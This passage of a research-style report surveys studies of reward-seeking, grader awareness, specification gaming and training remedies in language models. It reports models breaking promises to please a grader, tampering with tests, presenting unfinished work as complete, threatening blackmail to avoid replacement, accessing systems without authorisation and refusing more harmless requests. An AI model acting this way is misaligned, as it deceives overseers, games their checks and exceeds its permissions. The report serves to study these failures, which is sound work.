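To check that their measure didn't point to the grader for every model, the researchers built three models whose aims they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one party and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to leave out the instruction, so that pleasing the party looked like its own aim, and trained on the rewritten runs.

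On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing model, for example, had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measure, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users. This is plausible, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its size. Documents about one party might also be more convincing than documents about another, which would affect the gap but couldn't easily explain a difference between two versions of a model.

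A further check used two models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing tests until they learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that tampered. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected the gpt-oss model more strongly. The documents didn't mention tampering with tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to tamper.

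Cheating is different from reward-seeking. A model could skip difficult tests out of habit, with no idea that they are scored, and a reward-seeking model could behave perfectly because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

### The promise o3 broke

Højmark and colleagues then tested four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities. None had been through safety training, so the results show the effects of reinforcement learning before OpenAI tried to correct them, and they don't describe the o3 that people used.

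The gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest copy to the latest, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later copies hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about what anybody wants. The growth was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises. The researchers concluded that neither better absorption of documents nor longer reasoning explained the change.

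A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the next test involved honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

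| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late copy already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table before it read any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task changed little, but documents describing one that rewards honesty made a large difference. A tester who saw only the copy that had read the honesty documents would have thought it fairly honest.

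Early and late copies differed in the same way in a second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

The 87% is hard to explain as an attempt to do what OpenAI wanted because, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The late copy's written reasoning often makes the choice explicit. In one example, hand-picked by the researchers, it recalls the leadership's view that breaking a commitment always counts as a failure, then reasons that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It makes the promise intending to break it.

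The experiment covered one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the copies in other ways. It also can't show why the late copy follows the grader. A model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its goals unchanged, and these are different motives in the behavioural selection model. The original gpt-oss-120b was the closest thing to a finished product that the study tested. Its 33-point gap suggests some reward-seeking, though the size of a single gap is the less reliable part of the measure.

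### What models write about graders

Models like o3 reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined this reasoning during the same training run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the work when the scenario in the prompt doesn't include scoring or monitoring.

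On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model suggested that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tests. Metagaming in general also became more common on ability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because in one test metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a reason to do badly by telling it that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. As training went on, the model wrote much more about being tested. This increase disappeared when they told it instead that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment. This is evidence that the talk of tests was not just a verbal habit, since it became more common only where it could affect what the model should do.

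OpenAI later gave o3 alignment training, which had very different effects in different tests:

| Test | Runs with metagaming, before and after | Runs with misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that can't be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

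Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell why the last row looks like a success. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about graders out of its written reasoning.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, or at least rarely appears in writing. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts replies.

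These counts measure what models write, which isn't always a good guide to what they do. In one test, o3 wrote about a wider and wider range of things the grader might reward as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Models also sometimes follow the grader's preferences without mentioning the grader. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two copies of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of runs but acted on its preferences in 39 to 42%.

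The definition of metagaming also has a weakness, because a prompt rarely makes clear whether grading is part of the scenario. Someone who asks for a program and plans to test it may want the model to think about those tests, while someone else could write the same prompt and find such thoughts sinister. To tell which person wrote it, the model has to consider why someone sent the prompt, which could itself count as metagaming. The two-copy experiment avoids most of this difficulty because it measures what a model does when the grader and somebody else want different things.

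### Awareness that goes unspoken

Researchers at Anthropic look for thoughts about graders in a model's activations as well as in its writing, and report the results in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. Højmark and colleagues summarise two of these cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, simple classifiers showed that the network represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew over training.

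According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 card, in coding tasks with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of grading and 6% were actively exploitative. The 24% figure covers only these high-risk tasks, so it doesn't show that grader awareness rose from 5% to 24% between the two models.

A model that represents its grader isn't necessarily pursuing only the grader's approval. A programmer who knows which requirements a client will check may do a better job as a result. In the most informative experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, though some of that reward could have come from honest work on the task.

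Awareness of tests also makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but also that Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested. The drop in sycophancy could be real, or the model could be behaving better partly because it recognises the tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the AI evaluators used for that card came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that the card states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

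### How often models exploit a flawed score

*Specification gaming* means doing something because it scores well, even though users and developers didn't intend it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured it in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding.

In one test, a customer-service assistant must send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, an email assistant decides whether its user should read a colleague's message recommending a different email assistant. The researchers compared this decision with the one it made about a nearly identical message on replacing an assistant for Slack, the office chat program, to separate a reluctance to pass on bad news about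 itself from a general tendency to filter out such messages.

Every leading model tested exploited the score at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Most of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The result most likely to last comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%, so a model that had gamed the score in 10% of runs would then do so in about 13% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because so much of the training was in coding. Some of the increase could also reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough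 in a task to exploit it.

High rates of gaming don't establish that a model is pursuing a high score. In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. A simple program checks only that every article has a summary in the right format, and many models invented the missing one. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the share of runs with an invented summary was below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Skipping a summary fails the check, so a model pursuing a high score should have kept inventing them. Many of the models had probably assumed that the user wanted something in every slot. It seems less likely that they took the new instruction as a sign that the scoring had changed.

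Offering models a way out worked less well in the two coding settings where one test contains a mistake. Telling them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests also made a fairly small difference there, whereas a similar instruction nearly eliminated false entries in a sales log. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real developers can't forbid exploits they haven't thought of.

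Newer models still cheat in some conditions. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which that model changed a scoring system to give itself perfect marks, and two more in which it used unfair methods after considering whether they were ethical. All four are individual incidents from tests of dangerous abilities, and they don't show how often the model cheats.

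### Looking as if the work went well

In April 2026, Redwood Research published the account discussed earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 left work unfinished and presented it as complete. Its author proposes that current models are *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that they try to look as if they did a task well, whether or not they did. This differs from reward-seeking because the model needn't have a particular grader in mind.

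According to the account, the models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially when it wasn't immediately clear whether a part was finished, and then produce long lists of what they had done, sometimes with tick marks. When another AI pointed out an omission, they often called it future work or blamed a time limit that didn't exist, but even a hint from a human user usually got them to do the missing work. AI reviewers could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs in which the models cheated achieved less but looked better.

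This evidence comes mostly from one researcher's experience, along with other people's impressions. The researcher's use of the models was unusual, in that they were often left to work alone for long periods on problems near the limit of their abilities. The researcher expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see fewer of these failures. Some of the failures may reflect a lack of skill. For instance, an AI that summarises another AI's misleading report may believe the report.

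Redwood Research gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. These forecasts were for tasks as hard for the models as the author's were. It thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree.

Anthropic's tests of later models support the first forecast. In one, a model summarises a coding session in which tests failed and some features were never built. Digital Applied gives these rates of dishonest summaries:

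| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |

This is a large improvement within a few months, but about one in 20 sessions that went badly still ended with a dishonest summary. Mythos 5 was also more likely to call a real bug a design decision than to report it, which is a subtler way of making work look successful. Developers can measure dishonesty about failed tests and train against it, because a failed test is easy to check. The figures are much weaker evidence about the long research projects that Redwood's account is based on, and they don't test its prediction about work that is very hard to check.

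Anthropic's overall assessments improved less. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. In its card for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic now considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", because recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

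### One goal or a bundle of habits?

Current models would be much less useful if they sought reward in every situation. A request for advice on designing a program has no hidden answer key, and a model that always looked for one would waste much of its effort. Most people who use these models for such work don't see this happen. OpenAI also found low rates of metagaming in ordinary use, which suggests that models think about graders mostly in situations that resemble their training.

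Redwood Research doesn't claim that models have a single goal either. It suspects that most of the overselling comes from a mixture of motives and rules of thumb that did well in training and that the model doesn't consciously act on. Claude keeps writing inflated reports even for users who dislike them, which also suggests that it does so out of habit.

But a fixed habit can't explain the experiment with two copies, because the researchers invented the grader's preference about quotation marks, and no model could have had a habit of following it before then. To follow it, a copy had to apply what the documents said about the grader to a new program. The late copies of o3 therefore pursued the grader's approval flexibly, at least in coding and in the two honesty tests. This could still be one motive among many, active mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise. Højmark and colleagues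 allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. For example, a model might rely on simple rules about pleasing users in conversation and reason about graders only when it works as a coding agent.

It is not yet clear which features of a situation trigger the behaviour. Training exercises usually have a score, but they also tend to be long and involve little human contact, whereas ordinary conversations are short and people correct the model as they go. Redwood's author saw the most cheating and overselling in long runs without supervision, which could be explained by either the score or the lack of contact. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same long task with and without a visible score, and varying how often a person checks in. If the score is the cause, developers could reduce the problem by describing what they want in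 words instead of giving the model a number to raise. If the lack of contact is the cause, hiding the score won't help, and the problem will probably grow as people leave models to work alone for longer.

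## Can training be changed so that it favours the intended value?

If a goal's chance of emerging from training depends on its prior and its score, developers can try to change either one. They can teach a model to expect good behaviour from AI systems before they train it with rewards, or they can change what it learns from the rewards. Researchers have tried both, usually with a comparison model trained without the change, so their results also help show why a model learns one goal rather than a similar one.

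### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Few of the AIs in human writing calmly accept being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding more examples of such AIs to a model's training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added invented articles, textbook chapters and film plots to ordinary text, and these made up about 1% of the total. The AIs in these invented documents faced high-stakes choices, and they acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

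The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of scenarios but not those in a second set, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
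| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped more than removing mentions of AI from the text, and they helped even in situations they didn't cover. In the scenarios they did cover, they cut the odds of a bad choice by a factor of about eight, or three bits. In the earlier example of raters with fully predictable errors, 11 comparisons would cancel a three-bit advantage. The comparison is loose because the factor of eight comes from answers to a questionnaire, which aren't odds between goals, but it suggests that the advantage of a better prior won't last long if the feedback keeps counting against it.

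The advantage persisted after a mild form of post-training, in which the models learned from sample answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted after this training to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier for later training to suppress if the model has already learned to represent it.

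OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same documents on a stronger model. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI midtrained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, and another copy on the same number about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

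On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic tests, the order disappeared. The copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved similarly in five of seven chat tests, and each did better in one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. In tests where the models worked as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

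If stories about bad AIs improve behaviour as much as stories about good ones, the model can't simply be copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make misalignment a more prominent subject for the model. It also says they might make models better at recognising tests.

The two studies don't contradict each other. OpenAI used far less of this text than Tice and colleagues did in their main experiment, and the models of Tice and colleagues never went through reinforcement learning. Current assistants do, so OpenAI's result is the better guide to how well these particular stories would work in practice. That result doesn't rule out a benefit when safety training follows.

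### Explaining the reasons

Developers can also train a model on documents that explain what they want and why. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026) did this before training on sample answers, using documents about a *model spec*, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, this reduced the rate of misaligned actions by the open model Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7% in tests of agents, compared with 14% for a method that used only sample answers.

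In the same study, models trained on identical sample answers also behaved differently in other situations, depending on which spec they had read about first. Because only the earlier reading differed, this directly supports the idea that a model's prior determines which goal it learns when the feedback doesn't distinguish between them.

Anthropic looked for such methods because its Claude 4 models, in a fictional scenario, would sometimes threaten to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse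 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI resists very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
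| An AI resists them and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in almost the right situation made surprisingly little difference. An AI could resist temptation for many reasons, including caution, concern for the victim or failure to notice the opportunity. An example that states the reason for the action rules out some of the alternatives.

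The advice examples are better evidence that something general changed, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so the examples never show the AI declining to blackmail anyone. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated audit, ahead of models trained on far more text that resembled the tests. Anthropic used test-like examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from those examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

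Most of the benefit came from one step in preparing the advice. Claude Sonnet 4 reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to match. The misbehaviour rate was 1% with this step and 19% without it. The rewritten answers improved the behaviour of the same model that wrote them. It could already reason this way when shown the principles, and training made it more likely to do so unprompted. This is encouraging if the worry is that models know what people value but don't act on it.

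Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effect of the documents in OpenAI's experiment. Differences in the reinforcement learning may explain much of this, because Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI rewarded correct solutions to technical problems. Anthropic's documents also described the intended character in much more detail.

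Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed grading. In this report's terms, they improved the prior and then applied feedback that was mostly consistent with it, which is an easier case than feedback that rewards the proxy.

### Permission to cheat

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flawed grader to earn reward. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results: models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. None of this would have helped with the coding tasks. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, cheating makes the assistant more like the sort of character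 who would also do those other things.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the bad behaviour during training, then removes it before people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the technique to learning from examples. One of its instructions asked for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else.

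A small calculation shows why permission could matter. Suppose an honest assistant would cheat 1% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it, while a dishonest one would cheat 90% of the time either way. Each instance of cheating then multiplies the odds that the assistant is dishonest by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.01}=90\ \text{ without permission, and by }\ \frac{0.90}{0.90}=1\ \text{ with it}$$

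The cheating and the reward are the same whether or not the model has permission to cheat, but only permitted cheating fits an honest character. Inoculation therefore limits how much else the model learns from feedback that rewards the wrong thing, but it doesn't make the feedback favour the intended goal.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end. On a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the remedy isn't reliable everywhere.

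They then asked whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect as the instruction. This would help because developers can't write instructions for exploits they haven't anticipated. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view by every measure of belief they used. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had read no such documents.

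Their explanation is that the documents had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. Another set of documents easily created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views. The negative result also fits a less prominent finding by Tice and colleagues, whose stories about well-behaved AIs did not protect models from emergent misalignment. A model can seem sincere when asked about the intended belief and still generalise as though it held the opposite one.

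### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Other common remedies, such as mixing harmless data into the training set, can also leave some misalignment in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. It also behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

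They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. An instruction to format answers like the code in its training raised this to 25%. Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards worked much better, but the same instruction still produced misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time, around ten times as often as without the instruction.

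Inoculation has a related weakness, because the permission can become a cue for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When given that prompt again, the model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It did so 21.6% of the time when trained on another model's answers and 11.6% when trained on its own, a setup closer to reinforcement learning. In an experiment with insecure code, harmless prompts, such as one telling the model to seek the truth, also triggered misbehaviour.

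These experiments used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and many of the rates are low, but they are still a reason not to treat a clean test result as proof that a bad motive has gone. Training on good examples in one setting can teach a model to behave well only in that setting. Kutasov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they added descriptions of software tools to their chat-based safety training, the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though it never needed the tools during that training.

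### Training against flattery

Sycophancy allows a more direct fix, because developers can construct cases where the honest answer differs from the one most likely to please the user. Suppose a user asks whether a proof is correct, and the model finds an error. Another user submits the same proof and adds that they are sure it is right. The honest answer is still that the proof contains an error, but the answer most likely to please this user is that it is correct.

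*Consistency training* uses pairs like this. The developer takes the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to respond the same way when the question includes the user's opinion. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an example from Google DeepMind, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, by Irpan and colleagues. As the title indicates, the approach also helps against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

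This method is attractive because no rater has to know whether the proof is correct. The target comes from the model, so raters' preference for agreement can't bias it. In the earlier arithmetic, raters' predictable errors favoured approval, whereas each of these pairs counts against approval.

Consistency training can't correct the answer the model gives to the plain prompt, without any cues. If preference training has already made that answer overconfident, consistency training will copy the overconfidence into the answers to every other version of the prompt. The developer also has to choose cues that are irrelevant. A professor's opinion about an answer in their own field is evidence, and a model that learned to ignore it would be less flattering but also less accurate. The method protects only against cues that someone thought to include in the training.

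Automated methods may make such targeted fixes easier to find. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, with sycophancy and deception as leading examples. Each attempt involved training a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the results cover only failures that people know how to measure.

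OpenAI has tried changing the rewards more broadly, replacing 5% of the tasks in a reinforcement learning run with realistic situations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. The model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests than one from a run that used the same computing power, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the added tasks covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. The model also refused more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The effects of a small amount of good feedback can evidently spread well beyond its subject, as those of bad feedback do.

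### Better goals or better test-taking?

Anthropic's models have improved a great deal by the usual measures. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an audit that split developers' constitutions into about 200 testable rules and put models under pressure to break them. Claude Sonnet 4 broke them 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 2%.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.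 The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, but a model should care about not breaking into a stranger's computer even without them.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had reported that teaching reasons generalised well. Both can be true, because the two results may concern different kinds of task. Training on advice about dilemmas improved behaviour in stories about dilemmas, even when the model had to act instead of talk. A long technical task with a definite objective is less like that training and more like the exercises in which reinforcement learning rewards finishing at almost any cost.

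Models can also score better because they understand tests better. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* trained three open models on documents about the typical features of safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder names. The documents didn't describe how a model should behave. Even so, one model, Nemotron 49B, went from taking harmful actions in 56.3% of runs to 3.2% on a test like the one Kutasov and colleagues used. A second model also became consistently safer, and the third gave mixed results. The effect remained in answers that never mentioned a test. It might reflect greater caution in general, since Nemotron also refused more harmless requests, but the drop is as large as those produced by alignment training.

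Researchers at Anthropic tested the same possibility in a blackmail scenario by removing 28 directions in a model's activations associated with suspecting a test. The model then wrote that it was facing a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. So the earlier absence of blackmail depended partly on recognising the test. The model still did not resort to blackmail in the other 167 runs, which is hard to explain if recognition was all that restrained it, though the removal may have missed some of the model's awareness of the test.

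Another of their experiments is better evidence that training can change motives. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its principles when asked to reflect on a conversation, without training its behaviour in the conversation itself. Dishonesty on a test of invented information fell from 25% to 7%. When the researchers removed the directions that this training had strengthened, dishonesty rose to 22%. The principles were therefore helping to produce the honest answers, rather than just being available to recite afterwards. A model that expected its grader to check for those principles might rely on the same directions, so the result narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle which goal the directions serve.

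What a model writes also can't settle whether it has good values. After training on ethical advice, Claude Sonnet 4 considered blackmail, rejected it as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and remarked that the real test of a trustworthy AI is how it behaves when its goals are under threat. A model might write that because it has good values or because it has learned what a good answer looks like. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

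One remedy is to remove the signs of a test. OpenAI has taken real conversations with users, deleted the last reply and had a new model write its own. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of these simulated conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, but it recognised standard benchmarks nearly every time. Using this method to compare models before and after alignment training would show whether the improvement extends to ordinary use. The method can't detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

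Changing what a model believes about its grader, as in the experiment with copies of o3, would test its motive more directly. Before and after training a model on reasons, researchers could give two copies of it opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty. If the training changed the model's goal, the copies should differ less afterwards, because the model would be honest whatever it believed about the grader. If the training only taught it that graders reward principled answers, the copy that believes the grader doesn't reward honesty should go back to lying.

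## How much harm does a near miss do?

A system that pursues a close proxy for what people want may serve them almost as well as one that pursues what they actually want, or it may do them no good at all. The outcome depends less on how often the proxy is right than on the kind of errors it makes among the options it scores highest.

### When a miss costs a tenth

Suppose an AI compares 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest score. As in the earlier example of random noise in a reward model's score, each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect measure would gain that much. If the scores correlate with true value at 0.9, the expected gain is

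$$0.9\times 3.24\approx 2.92$$

The miss costs a tenth of the possible gain, and it still costs a tenth if the AI compares a million plans.

Occasional enormous errors change this. Suppose most errors are small, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/x^3$. The table shows the true value gained, in standard deviations, with errors scaled to give a correlation of 0.9 in both cases.

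| Plans compared | Perfect measure | Bell-curve errors | Errors with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | about 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | about 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.4 | about 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a plan could score 10 by being ten standard deviations better than average, which happens about once in $10^{23}$ plans, or by being an ordinary plan with an error of 10, which happens about once in 5,700. The top-scoring plan is therefore almost always an ordinary one with a huge error, and choosing it does little more good than choosing at random. A developer who knew only the correlation couldn't tell which column applied.

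Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both assume that the errors are independent of true value. The gain vanishes in the limit if the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a much lighter tail. It grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues also showed that penalising a model for drifting from its starting point doesn't reliably solve the problem. If a reward model overrates one strange answer by a million points, the assistant has to give that answer only once in a million replies to raise its average score by a point. Such a rare change incurs almost no penalty, and the other replies needn't improve. But they think training would more likely lead to a different way of earning a high score.

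Real reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found nothing that a model could easily exploit. They therefore suspect that the overoptimisation described earlier comes instead from errors that depend on how good the answer is.

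In a variant of the calculation, a reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and the errors are light-tailed and average zero. If the errors vary twice as much as quality does, nearly all the very highest scores still belong to these mediocre answers. However hard the system selects for high scores, it then gets an answer at most about one standard deviation above average.

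### When the goal leaves something out

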